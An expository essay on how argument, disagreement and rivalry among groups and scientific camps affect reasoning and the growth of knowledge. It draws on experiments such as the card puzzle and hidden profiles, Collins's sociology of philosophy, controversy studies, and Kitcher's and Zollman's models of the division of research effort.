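Later studies found smaller but still large gains. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) lists one in which success rose from 9 to 50 per cent and another with a rise from 20 to 63 per cent. When Mercier, Girotto and colleagues (2015) asked people in several countries to guess how groups would do on the puzzle, every sample guessed too low, including a sample of psychologists who study reasoning (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

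Arguing to win may not spoil the benefit when people can check the answer. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) replaced discussion of the card puzzle with auctions in which participants had conflicting interests. These participants learned as much as people in cooperative groups did. The researchers attributed this to seeing the payoffs and pooling information, so the study shows that rivals can learn from each other under the right rules, but it is weaker evidence about rivals who argue.

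### Is it the argument or the confidence?

In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested whether groups follow whoever sounds surest. They used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants gave an answer and then read another person's printed argument, with no sign of how confident the writer was. Participants with a wrong answer changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they read an argument for the right one. Participants with the right answer never changed their minds in the 35 cases where they read an argument for the wrong one.

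The researchers then gave Swiss students a harder puzzle. A married man is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, a married man is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell. The share of students who got it right rose from 22 per cent when they worked alone to 63 per cent after discussion. In eleven groups at least one member had started with the right answer, and all eleven adopted it. In four of those groups, the most confident member had started with a wrong answer.

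The count of eleven leaves out a group that rejected the right answer on the ground that a widower, for instance, might be neither married nor unmarried. Trouche and colleagues excluded it because its members understood the logic. (They had found a verbal dispute inside a logic puzzle.)

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the diffusion of counter-intuitive beliefs*, found that a surprising right answer spread through large groups when members could argue, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

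### A theory of why people reason

If people can recognize a good argument, it is puzzling that they so often fail to think of it. To explain this, Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved mainly to help people convince others and judge whether to be convinced, rather than to help individuals think better alone. In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier derives two predictions from this.

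We would expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce reasons. A speaker gains little by finding arguments for the other side, and waiting for the listener's objections takes less effort than perfecting an argument in advance. We would expect people to be demanding but fair when they judge someone else's reasons, because they could be misled by accepting bad arguments or miss something useful by rejecting good ones.

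Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues tested this in 2016. People solved simple logic problems and explained their answers. The researchers then showed them one of their own explanations as if it came from somebody else who had answered differently. About half the participants didn't notice the switch, and more than half of those rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when it was bad.

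Critics doubt that people judge arguments so fairly. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more fault with the study it disliked, and both said they had become surer of their original view. Mercier replies that people reading alone think of objections that nobody is there to answer, whereas in conversation the other person could respond. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can blame any unfair judgment on the arguments the reader produced.

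Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, cites an experiment that gives his view some support. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then discuss it with a chatbot that responded to their particular reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later.

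Other critics accept the experiments but question the evolutionary story. Michael Tomasello thinks that people also reason to make good decisions together, when it matters little who wins the argument. The zoo experiments fit his view better, since the children gave more reasons when they were not competing. Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit many of their mental skills through culture rather than genes. The card puzzle tests how students reason now, so its results cannot show which account of the origins of reasoning is correct.

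### When the majority has the wrong answer

Groups have less of an advantage over individuals when the right answer is harder to demonstrate. Massolo and colleagues asked 239 students in Argentina whether the conclusions of eight short arguments followed from their premises. Groups did slightly better overall, with 6.1 correct answers against 5.7 for individuals, but they did worse on invalid arguments with believable conclusions. One of these argued that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses, so some writers are not famous women.

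The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because they would still hold if every writer were a famous woman who didn't act. Individuals judged such arguments correctly 61 per cent of the time and groups 50 per cent. Everyone in a group already believed the conclusion, so nobody had a motive to look for the flaw.

Massolo and Traversi (2025), in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, used the same kind of task with arguments about abortion. Groups again did better than individuals, with 77 per cent correct against 67. The researchers conclude that groups tend to settle on the correct answer when the arguments are about plain facts, and on the majority's answer when they are about abortion.

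The study's figures make this contrast doubtful. The two explanations differ most when only one member of a group starts with the right answer. Those groups ended up right 27 per cent of the time on the factual arguments and 7 times out of 17 on the arguments about abortion. Unlike in the Swiss groups, a lone member with the right answer usually failed to persuade the others on either topic. One likely reason is that the students could only answer yes or no, so some had guessed correctly and had no argument to offer. The study also provides little evidence about opposing camps, since 92 per cent of the students were on the same side about abortion.

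### Does dissent have to be sincere?

In the card puzzle everyone sees the same four cards, but members of a committee often know different things, so they can choose badly even if each of them reasons well. Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates, Frank and Eva. Three points favour Frank, and all three members know them. Six points favour Eva, but they are split among the members, two each. Each member therefore prefers Frank by three points to two, although Eva would win by six to three if they shared everything they knew. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

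Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave 135 groups of three a problem of this kind, with four candidates. Groups whose members all first preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members disagreed found it more often, even when every member began with a wrong choice, and they did best when one member already favoured the right candidate. Disagreement helped mainly because it made people discuss the candidates more thoroughly, which brought out what each of them knew.

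A group without dissenters could appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the majority. In 2002 Schulz-Hardt and two colleagues compared this with real disagreement among 201 managers and employees, who could ask for more information before deciding. Most groups preferred information that supported their favourite option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

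Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one known to believe the position she was assigned. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of them. In another of Nemeth's experiments, people who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for their original view. These results suggest that Mill was right to want people to hear objections from those who believe them. An appointed critic may still be better than none, because a role-player can point out a real flaw. But the group can easily hear her out, feel that it has done its duty, and carry on as before.

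### Why do some discussions make people more extreme?

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it was already leaning, which psychologists call group polarization. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni had French secondary-school students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they liked, and Americans, whom they didn't. Afterwards they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less.

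Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein found the same with adults in 2005. They had about sixty people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city. The Boulder groups became more liberal and most of the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Differences of opinion within the groups also shrank.

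Daniel Isenberg reviewed such studies in 1986 and found evidence for two causes. People want to compare well with the rest of their group, and they hear mostly arguments for the side the group already favours. He thought the second had the larger effect. As with the hidden profile, the members could learn more from the arguments on the other side, but none of them is likely to make those arguments.

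| Discussion | Could members show that an answer was right? | Did they disagree at the start? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card puzzle | Yes | Often | Many more right answers |
| Bad arguments for believable conclusions | Yes, with difficulty | Not about the conclusion | Groups did worse than individuals |
| Hidden profile, same first choice | Only by pooling what they knew | No | Hardly any right choices |
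| Hidden profile, different first choices | Only by pooling what they knew | Yes | More right choices |
| Colorado groups | No | Only a little | More extreme views |

When people can demonstrate that an answer is right, one person with a good argument can correct everybody else. If group members disagree at first, somebody has a reason to make that argument. Mercier adds that members need a shared interest in getting the answer right, which the competing children in the zoo game lacked.

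Disagreement seems to help even when nobody can prove an answer. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters with varied views to Texas for a long weekend. The voters read balanced briefings and discussed subjects such as immigration and health care in small moderated groups. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals and came to dislike each other less. The briefings and moderators may have contributed as much as the mix of opinions, and the convergence does not show that participants' views became more accurate.

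### What about arguments that last for years?

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the participants rarely had a reputation to protect and could forget the subject afterwards. Someone who has defended a theory for twenty years may find it much harder to accept a good argument against it than a student who has spent two minutes on a puzzle about a bat and a ball. If so, people with more at stake are less open-minded than these experiments suggest.

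The experiments may also underestimate the benefits of arguing to win. Fisher and colleagues mention an unpublished study in which people who argued to win sought out better-informed opponents and produced better arguments. They suggest that a view may improve over time if determined opponents keep attacking it, but a twenty-minute discussion leaves little time for that.

Psychologists can score the card puzzle because they know the answer. In an ongoing dispute between scientists, nobody knows the answer yet, and often nobody has collected the evidence that would settle it. The pupils in Tarragona could argue only from the texts on their desks, but when Murchison wanted to prove De la Beche wrong about the fossils, he could go to Devon and look at the rocks.

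## Why do intellectual fields divide into rival camps?

Long arguments usually take place in front of a whole field. Murchison and De la Beche each had a reputation to protect and colleagues to win over, and in many subjects disputes like theirs divide the field into schools with their own leaders, followers and journals. The sociologist Randall Collins attributes this to competition for attention. *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (Collins, 2002) summarizes his theory, which is based on his comparative history of philosophers in Europe, the Islamic world, India, China and Japan, and uses it to explain why some disputes are much nastier than others.

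People in a field can follow only a few lines of argument at a time, and Collins calls this limited focus an attention space. To enter it, a thinker must offer something new that others can argue about, since a pupil who only repeats a famous teacher has no chance of independent recognition. Important thinkers therefore tend to appear with rivals. In creative periods Collins finds at least two recognized positions and usually three or more, but rarely as many as six, a pattern he calls the law of small numbers. When more positions than that compete, some fail to attract pupils and die out, and when only one is left, the field keeps repeating an old orthodoxy.

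Rivals also shape each other's views. A philosopher who wants attention has to differ from people who nearly agree with her as well as from her opponents, so when one position changes, others change in response. In the 1930s the logical positivists, who modelled philosophy on science, and the existentialists, who started from lived experience, each stood for what the other most despised. Yet Rudolf Carnap, from the positivist camp, and Martin Heidegger, from the existentialist one, had both studied with Heinrich Rickert. If people take up positions partly to stand out, two camps may be further apart than the evidence warrants.

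### Strong schools split and weak ones merge

The number of camps depends partly on who can make a living from ideas. Around 1800, when German universities began to reward original research, the Idealist philosophers led the reform and benefited from it. With more room for rival positions, they soon split into followers of Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others. Much the same happened in Paris after the Second World War, when Sartre, Merleau-Ponty and Camus became famous together and then fell out. They quarrelled about politics, but Collins thinks each also needed to differ from the others to have an independent reputation.

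Schools that are losing support merge instead. The followers of Thomas Aquinas and those of Duns Scotus had been rivals for centuries when, in the early seventeenth century, new thinkers outside the universities began to make both look out of date. Francisco Suárez then combined the two traditions in a single system. On Collins's account, they merged because they had shared opponents, not because they had finally answered each other's objections.

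### What is a solved problem worth?

Collins claims that people who merely settle questions get less recognition than people who give their colleagues new work. Gettier's fame fits this claim well, because other philosophers spent decades responding to his three-page paper. They would have had less to write about if everyone had accepted one definition of knowledge.

If Collins is right, the way of ending a dispute that would add most to shared knowledge may be bad for the people arguing. This suggests another reason why philosophers converge so little. Chalmers pointed out that they can nearly always find a premise to reject, and Collins's theory implies that they can also build a reputation by rejecting one.

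The effect should be weaker in fields whose members agree on what a solution looks like. Andrew Wiles, for example, became famous for settling a question more than three hundred years old. Collins limits the law of small numbers to philosophy, the humanities and the social sciences, and sets aside how far the natural sciences have reached consensus and what kind of organization made it possible. But he describes the modern natural sciences as "rapid-discovery science", in which researchers quickly settle one round of controversy and build the next on it. They typically quarrel over who made a discovery first, which presupposes that they agree it was a discovery.

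### Why Schopenhauer hated Hegel

In 1820 Arthur Schopenhauer began lecturing at the University of Berlin, where Hegel was the leading philosopher. He scheduled his lectures at the same hour as Hegel's, and hardly anyone came. Students had to choose between the two lectures, even if they agreed with parts of both philosophies. The two men were therefore adversaries over their audience by Dutilh Novaes's definition, whether or not they disagreed about metaphysics.

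Schopenhauer had good reason for his hopes. He had studied under Fichte, as Collins says Hegel had, and had good connections in Goethe's circle. But the Idealists had filled the available places, and his theory, that the world is fundamentally will, looked like another version of Fichte's. He spent years abusing Hegel in print. Schopenhauer finally became famous in the 1850s, when Hegel had been dead for twenty years and German readers had turned against him. Schopenhauer's central doctrine was still the one he had published in 1818. Wagner and Nietzsche later took up his ideas.

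Collins generalizes from such cases that bitterness grows with disappointed ambition and is often worst among those just below the top, who know that the field could just as well have been built on their ideas. He expects intellectuals to make their sharpest attacks as they move from early to mid-career. He admits that testing this would require biographies of unsuccessful intellectuals, which people rarely write.

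Rivalry is more intense between camps whose work is similar. In the 1970s, two schools of sociology both studied how people make sense of everyday life. The older school, the symbolic interactionists, complained that the newer one, the ethnomethodologists, made absurd claims, and also that symbolic interactionists had made those claims first. These complaints are inconsistent as arguments about society, but they make sense as a defence of the older school's place in the field.

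Collins also describes conditions that affect whole groups:

| Condition | One of his cases | How bitter |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals meet in a lively centre where alliances shift | Wang An-shih and Su Shih, political opponents in eleventh-century China, painted and wrote poetry together | Little |
| Each school has its own funds and posts | Late medieval schools of philosophy controlled separate universities | Moderate, with much routine abuse |
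| Outsiders enter a field and call its methods obsolete | James Watson's molecular biologists tried to remake biology at Harvard | Often considerable |
| A new way of making a living from ideas displaces an old one | Descartes's generation dismissed university philosophy | Widespread but impersonal |
| A school can call on the state | In ninth-century Baghdad, the caliph imprisoned the scholar Ibn Hanbal for resisting an official theology | Extreme |

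The same kinds of people can therefore argue civilly in one setting and viciously in another. In eleventh- and twelfth-century Spain, Muslim and Jewish scholars served at the same small courts and discussed philosophy with each other. Collins says that Muslim and Jewish intellectuals who attack each other in the Middle East are much more polite when they meet at British or American universities, where they share committees and conferences. But the scholars who take jobs abroad may have been less hostile to begin with.

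### How good is the evidence for the law?

Collins based the law of small numbers on comparisons across many periods and countries, but his measure of success is a weakness. In *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998), he ranked thinkers largely by how much space later histories gave them. A historian with four hundred pages has to reduce a crowded decade to a few schools, so the small number may reflect how histories are written rather than how many schools were active at the time. The 2002 article mentions Nicolai Hartmann, who in the early 1920s seemed as promising as Heidegger but gets much less space today.

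The count also depends on which thinkers we compare. The German Idealists count as one position if we compare them with their critics and at least four if we compare them with one another. Collins restricts the law to creative fields and classes fields with only one position as stagnant, so they aren't counterexamples. He therefore needs a way to recognize creativity without counting rivals.

One of his examples of merging fits badly. He places the Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti among the "last gasps" of Buddhism in India, when its universities were losing their support. But Dharmakīrti probably lived in the sixth or seventh century, and the great Buddhist universities lasted until about 1200.

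The theory also leaves little room for people to change their minds because of evidence. Collins holds that a school with secure funding can survive any amount of criticism without giving up its basic framework. North American geologists had secure posts in the 1960s and accepted continental drift anyway. He could answer that he had excluded the natural sciences, but then the law covers only fields where decisive evidence is scarce. That scarcity might be enough to explain why camps in those fields last. In a better test, researchers would use a field's journals and letters to count the schools that people argued about at the time, without knowing who later became famous.

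### What is the score with three sides?

Standard theories of argument start from two people, one defending a claim and one doubting it. Lewiński and Aakhus (2023), in *The Dyadic Reduction*, trace this model to ancient dialectic and criticize it. They call an argument among several parties with several positions a polylogue. Lewiński (2014), in *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework*, considers an academic committee choosing its researcher of the year. He says an analyst can make such a discussion look two-sided by merging the parties into two camps or by splitting the discussion into a series of two-party arguments.

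Treating different opponents as one side hides differences that matter. *Toward Polylogical Analysis of Argumentation* (2014) criticizes a well-known analysis of how the oil company Shell answered its critics. Shell was speaking mainly to the general public, with the campaigners against it as a second audience, but the analysis grouped both as "opponents". It therefore could not show how Shell might win over one group at the expense of the other. Arguers can make a similar mistake when they offer two options as if there were no others, a false dilemma that Lewiński discusses in *Polylogical fallacies*. For example, a Berlin student who had to choose between Hegel and Schelling would never have considered Schopenhauer.

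Splitting the discussion into duels can leave it without a winner. Suppose the committee has three members and three candidates, Ito, Jansen and Khan:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Ito | Jansen | Khan |
| Second member | Jansen | Khan | Ito |
| Third member | Khan | Ito | Jansen |

Ito beats Jansen, Jansen beats Khan, and Khan beats Ito, each by two votes to one. Every pairing has a clear result, but the committee has no overall winner. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from three with three positions to fifteen with six.

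When a field has more than two camps, two rivals can both gain from a fierce and even sincere argument, although the contest for attention is zero-sum. Suppose that an older school has 60 per cent of a field's attention and two younger schools have 20 per cent each. The younger schools attack each other for ten years, everyone reads their exchanges, and each ends up with 40 per cent while the older school falls to 20. The younger schools' combined gain equals the older school's loss. The existentialists and logical positivists may have helped each other in this way, since the neo-Kantians were among those they displaced.

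### Who should we expect to prevail?

Robert Merton, one of the founders of the sociology of science, gave a more hopeful account of rivalry in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), which described four norms that he thought governed scientific life. Scientists should judge a claim by impersonal standards, whoever makes it (universalism). Findings belong to everyone, though discoverers keep the credit (his term was communism). The institution of science should favour knowledge over private advantage (disinterestedness). Scientists should hold back judgment while they examine a claim by empirical and logical standards (organized scepticism).

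Hillmert (2021), in *Normative Structure of Social Science*, stresses that disinterestedness describes the institution and not the character of individual scientists. A chemist may be vain, provided that other chemists check her results. Ambitious rivals can even be useful, because they have a motive to check. Where Merton's norms work, the better-supported claim should prevail whichever camp it comes from, but on Collins's theory a good idea may fail because the field has no room for it.

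Scientists don't always endorse these norms. In 1974 Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks. Many of them thought a researcher's strong commitment to his own theory was useful, since a new idea might otherwise be abandoned before anyone had developed it.

The French sociologist Bruno Latour expected the side with more allies to prevail, and he counted instruments, microbes and other things as allies, as well as people. In *Science in Action* (1987), he described a reader who doubts a scientific paper and finds that it relies on earlier papers, which rely on instruments and laboratory records. To keep doubting, the reader eventually needs his own laboratory, and most doubters give up long before that. Latour also argued that nobody can explain the end of a controversy by saying that nature was on the winning side, because people learn what nature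 is like only once the controversy has ended.

This is a useful warning to anyone studying an open dispute, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why allies join. Geologists who came to accept continental drift did so largely because magnetic measurements from different places agreed, and a theory that leaves this out can explain the agreement only as luck.

Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, in a 1995 comparison, sorted studies of scientific controversy into four types. They give different explanations of how a controversy closes:

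| Account | Who prevails |
|---|---|
| Merton's norms | Whoever's claims survive impersonal scrutiny |
| Positivist | The side with superior knowledge, as far as the scientific question goes |
| Group politics | The group with more money, status or political support |
| Sociology of scientific knowledge | The side that is more persuasive or better connected among scientists |
| Social structural | The side that suits the dominant institutions of society |
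| Latour | The side with so many allies that doubting it costs too much |
| Collins | A few well-placed camps, seldom just one |

One of their cases is the claim by the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that very large doses of vitamin C help cancer patients. Specialists at the Mayo Clinic tested it in two randomized trials, published in 1979 and 1985, and found no benefit. A positivist would consider the scientific question settled and ask why some people still believed Pauling. A student of group politics would look at the contest between cancer researchers and the health food movement. A sociologist of scientific knowledge would point out that the Mayo researchers designed the trials around their own ideas of how a cancer drug works. A structural analyst would stress that vitamin C is cheap, cannot be patented and threatens the business of cancer treatment.

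Martin and Richards prefer to combine approaches. They concluded that the trials had not disproved Pauling's specific claims, and that the medical profession seemed to be closing the question by preventing more trials. Researchers later began new trials after finding that vitamin C injected into a vein reaches far higher blood levels than pills can produce. A large Chinese trial published in 2022 found no overall benefit in advanced bowel cancer, while a small American one in 2024 reported longer survival in pancreatic cancer. Institutional power may help explain why the question was quiet for so long, but it did not stop researchers from returning to it when they had a new reason.

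Martin and Richards also argue that sociologists who study both sides in exactly the same way help the side with less scientific authority, even if they mean to be neutral. That side has less to lose when a sociologist explains each side's beliefs by its interests.

### How often do researchers disagree in print?

In *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021), Wout Lamers and colleagues measured open disagreement in more than four million articles published from 2000 to 2015. They searched sentences that cite other work for phrases that signal conflict or controversy, and checked samples by hand. They found disagreement in only 0.31 per cent of citing sentences. The rate was 0.61 per cent in the social sciences and humanities, 0.41 in biomedicine and health, 0.29 in the life and earth sciences, 0.15 in the physical sciences and engineering, and 0.06 in mathematics and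 computer science.

The tenfold difference between the extremes fits Collins's view that lasting camps are more typical of philosophy and the social sciences. But it may partly reflect how scholars in each field word their disagreements. A mathematician who finds a mistake can publish a counterexample without writing that the matter is controversial. The count also misses scholars who dismiss a rival's work so completely that they don't cite it.

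A broader definition gives a much higher figure. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,746 papers on language technology and classed 19 per cent of citations as "contrasting". This category includes citations of any competing method that a paper tries to improve on, so a contrasting citation need not dispute anything in the cited work. The sixtyfold difference between the two studies therefore doesn't show that researchers have become more quarrelsome.

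Liu and colleagues mainly studied what happens when language models write these sentences. They removed each citing sentence and had six models, including GPT-5.1, replace it. The share of contrasting citations fell to between 10.7 and 17.2 per cent. Where the human author had written a contrasting sentence, the models did the same only 35 to 51 per cent of the time. Their input included little more than the sentences on either side, which often wasn't enough to identify the author's objection. Still, if researchers let models draft such passages from little context, open disagreement could become rarer in print even though no one had changed their mind.

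AI may also affect how crowded fields become. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes a study of 41.3 million papers that linked AI use to a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and 22 per cent less engagement between scientists. If more people work on fewer topics, Collins's theory would predict that more of them get squeezed out.

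### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die rather than because they are persuaded. If leading scientists do keep rivals out of a field, the field should change after a leading scientist dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, using 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They compared 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked with similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

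After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison predicted, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Five years later, the gain offset the loss. The new papers were often important. People who had never worked with the star published about 38 per cent more papers that became the most cited 1 per cent of their year, but no more little-cited papers.

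Most of the extra papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before, and not from the star's established competitors. They took up its central topics but drew on ideas from elsewhere. This supports Collins's picture of a limited number of places, one of which had come free. It fits less well with his emphasis on early contacts at the centre of a field, since the newcomers had been working outside it. (The study is also about the life sciences, which he left aside.)

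The stars don't seem to have kept people out by controlling money or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the main panels that judged grant applications, and another three were journal editors. The increase was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially eminent scientist. Azoulay and colleagues infer that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own subfield. They also found signs that close-knit collaborators could keep discouraging newcomers after the star's death. These comparisons between subfields are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the main result.

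Planck's remark is about opponents who cannot be persuaded, but the study did not measure anyone's opinions. Earlier research had found little sign that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) therefore attributes the inertia to the position and influence of established scientists more than to age alone.

A larger study gave new evidence that age matters. Haochuan Cui and three colleagues followed 12.5 million scientists and reported in *Science* in 2026 that scientists produce less "disruptive" work as their careers go on, though they get better at combining existing ideas. According to Pittwire (2026), the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the average age of the papers a scientist cites also rises by about a month with each year of her career. James Evans, one of the researchers, said in Steimer (2026), *New research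 shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas.

Their measure of disruption is too weak to support that conclusion. It counts a paper as disruptive if more later papers cite it without its references than cite it together with them. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper can get a positive score from only three later papers. If two cite it alone and one cites it with its references, the score is (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. When they labelled every country in the researchers' own data, Iraq and Nigeria ranked as the most disruptive, with 57.5 and 56 per cent of their articles above zero, against 26.9 per cent for China. They conclude that the index tracks citation habits, which differ between countries and generations for many reasons. Azoulay and colleagues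 used a similar index when they reported that newcomers had not radically disrupted the stars' subfields, so that finding is less secure than their count of who published.

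## Does rivalry help a community find the truth?

The subfields that outsiders entered after a star scientist died may have had too many people following one approach while the star was alive. Nobody knows in advance which approach will work, so a field does better if its members try several. Philosophers and economists have built mathematical models to find out whether competition can spread researchers sensibly across approaches, even when each is only trying to win.

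### Five researchers and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models and guess. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more likely to give the answer, so every chemist uses them and nobody tries the models.

Suppose method A has at most a 60 per cent chance of working, method B has at most a 30 per cent chance, and they cannot both work. Each researcher who joins a method closes half the gap between its current chance and its maximum. The first person on A therefore provides a 30 per cent chance of success, and the second adds 15 percentage points. A fifth person would add less than 2 points on A, but 15 as the first person on B.

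| Researchers on A | Researchers on B | Chance that the community succeeds | Chance of the prize for each person on A | Chance of the prize for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 58% | 11.6% | – |
| 4 | 1 | 71% | 14.1% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 75% | 17.5% | 11.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 71% | 22.5% | 8.8% |

The community does best with three people on A and two on B. Kitcher gives a general formula for returns that diminish like this. If there are *N* researchers, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the best possible chances of the two methods, and *k* measures how quickly the methods respond to extra work, the number who should use the better method is

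*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

In the example *k* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and *n* comes to 3.

If each researcher simply chooses the more promising method, all five use A. Now suppose they want a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. By moving from A to B, one of them raises her own chance from 11.6 to 15 per cent. Nobody follows her, because a second person on B would have a chance of only 11.3 per cent, against 14.1 per cent for staying. Her ambition has raised the community's chance of success from 58 to 71 per cent, though not to the best possible 75. (Ten prize-seekers would come closer. They would settle at seven and three, with an 86 per cent chance of success when the best possible is 87.)

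Researchers who cared only about the community's success could reach 75 per cent by agreeing on who does what. Competition does nearly as well without any agreement. Stubbornness can have the same effect. Kitcher thinks the chemist Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to keep defending phlogiston, the substance that burning was supposed to release, after nearly everyone else had given it up. But he thinks Priestley and a few others did chemistry no harm by giving the theory every chance.

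### What the prize has to reward

Kitcher's result depends on how a method's chance of success grows as more people work on it. If method B is useless until three people work on it, anyone who moves to it alone has no chance of the prize, so all five stay on A. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can bring a whole team of graduate students to B.

The researchers also have to know the odds and what everyone else is doing. The philosophers Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon's main criticism of Kitcher's model, on Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, is that it gives scientists too much of this knowledge. Suppose all five researchers in the example are on A, but each can see only two of the others. Each thinks that three people, including herself, are sharing A, which would give her a 17.5 per cent chance of the prize. That is better than the 15 per cent she would get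 by moving to B, so nobody moves.

Michael Strevens defends a harsher system of rewards in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). Scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and almost none to those close behind. Strevens argues that this allocates effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society, even though it looks unfair to the runners-up. A second discovery of the same thing adds little, so society has little reason to reward it.

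A second discovery does add something if the first may be wrong. Kitcher assumed that everyone can recognize a correct answer. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that many published findings do not hold up when other scientists repeat the work, and that the priority rule discourages them from repeating it. A researcher who rushes out a false result can then get the credit, while the colleague who would have caught the mistake has moved on to something new. The rule works best where results are easy to check, as with a factorization or a chess problem.

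### Can scientists share too much?

Researchers influence one another through their results as well as through competition for credit. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled the influence of results with a group of doctors who have an old drug that works for half of their patients and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with some degree of confidence that the new drug is better.

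1. Doctors whose credence is above 0.5 give the new drug to their next patients, and the others give the old one.
2. Each doctor sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.
3. She revises her credence by the laws of probability, and the next round begins.

In Zollman's simulations the new drug was better, with a success rate of 50.1 per cent. Groups in which every doctor saw everyone's results reached agreement faster than groups arranged in a ring, where each doctor saw only two neighbours' results, but the fully connected groups agreed on the wrong drug more often. If all the doctors see the same unlucky results from the new drug, they may all go back to the old one, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, some doctors don't see those results and keep using the new drug.

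*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran the simulations with a wider range of numbers. With ten doctors who each treated 1,000 patients a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was 51 per cent, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. This happens because misleading results become rarer as the success rate rises. About 46 per cent of batches of 1,000 patients wrongly make the new drug look worse than the old one when its rate is 50.1 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent when it is 52.5 per cent.

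Larger groups also gain little from being arranged in a ring. With 100 doctors and a success rate of 50.1 per cent, fully connected groups chose the right drug 99.12 per cent of the time and rings always did. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected groups. Limiting communication between scientists therefore helps only when the group is small, the data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think it is a strange remedy for a shortage of data. They would rather let everyone see all the results, and either have some researchers keep testing the less popular option or require more evidence before anyone drops it.

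Zollman also found that stubbornness can replace isolation. If the doctors begin with very firm opinions, a bad batch of results doesn't sway them, and they do best when everyone shares everything. But doctors who are both stubborn and isolated may never agree. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that the mechanisms that preserve alternatives can also delay agreement on a theory that works. This is a drawback of the steadfastness that some philosophers recommend to peers who disagree.

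### The ulcer story again

The best-known real example of Zollman's effect was the research on stomach ulcers. On the usual account, scientists gave up the bacterial hypothesis because Palmer's misleading 1954 study reached so many of them. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann checked this in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) by searching English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer published. Of 162 papers, 145 contained "acid" or a word that includes it, but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. Researchers had apparently lost interest in the hypothesis before Palmer's study appeared.

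The search did not cover papers in other languages and could not capture unpublished opinions. Still, its result removes the main historical support for the claim that scientists can share too much. Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find, because scientists seldom abandon a good hypothesis altogether, and when they do, there are usually other causes, such as dogmatism. They also point out that a widely read mistake has more readers who might notice it. Palmer cited a paper that warned against the kind of stain he used.

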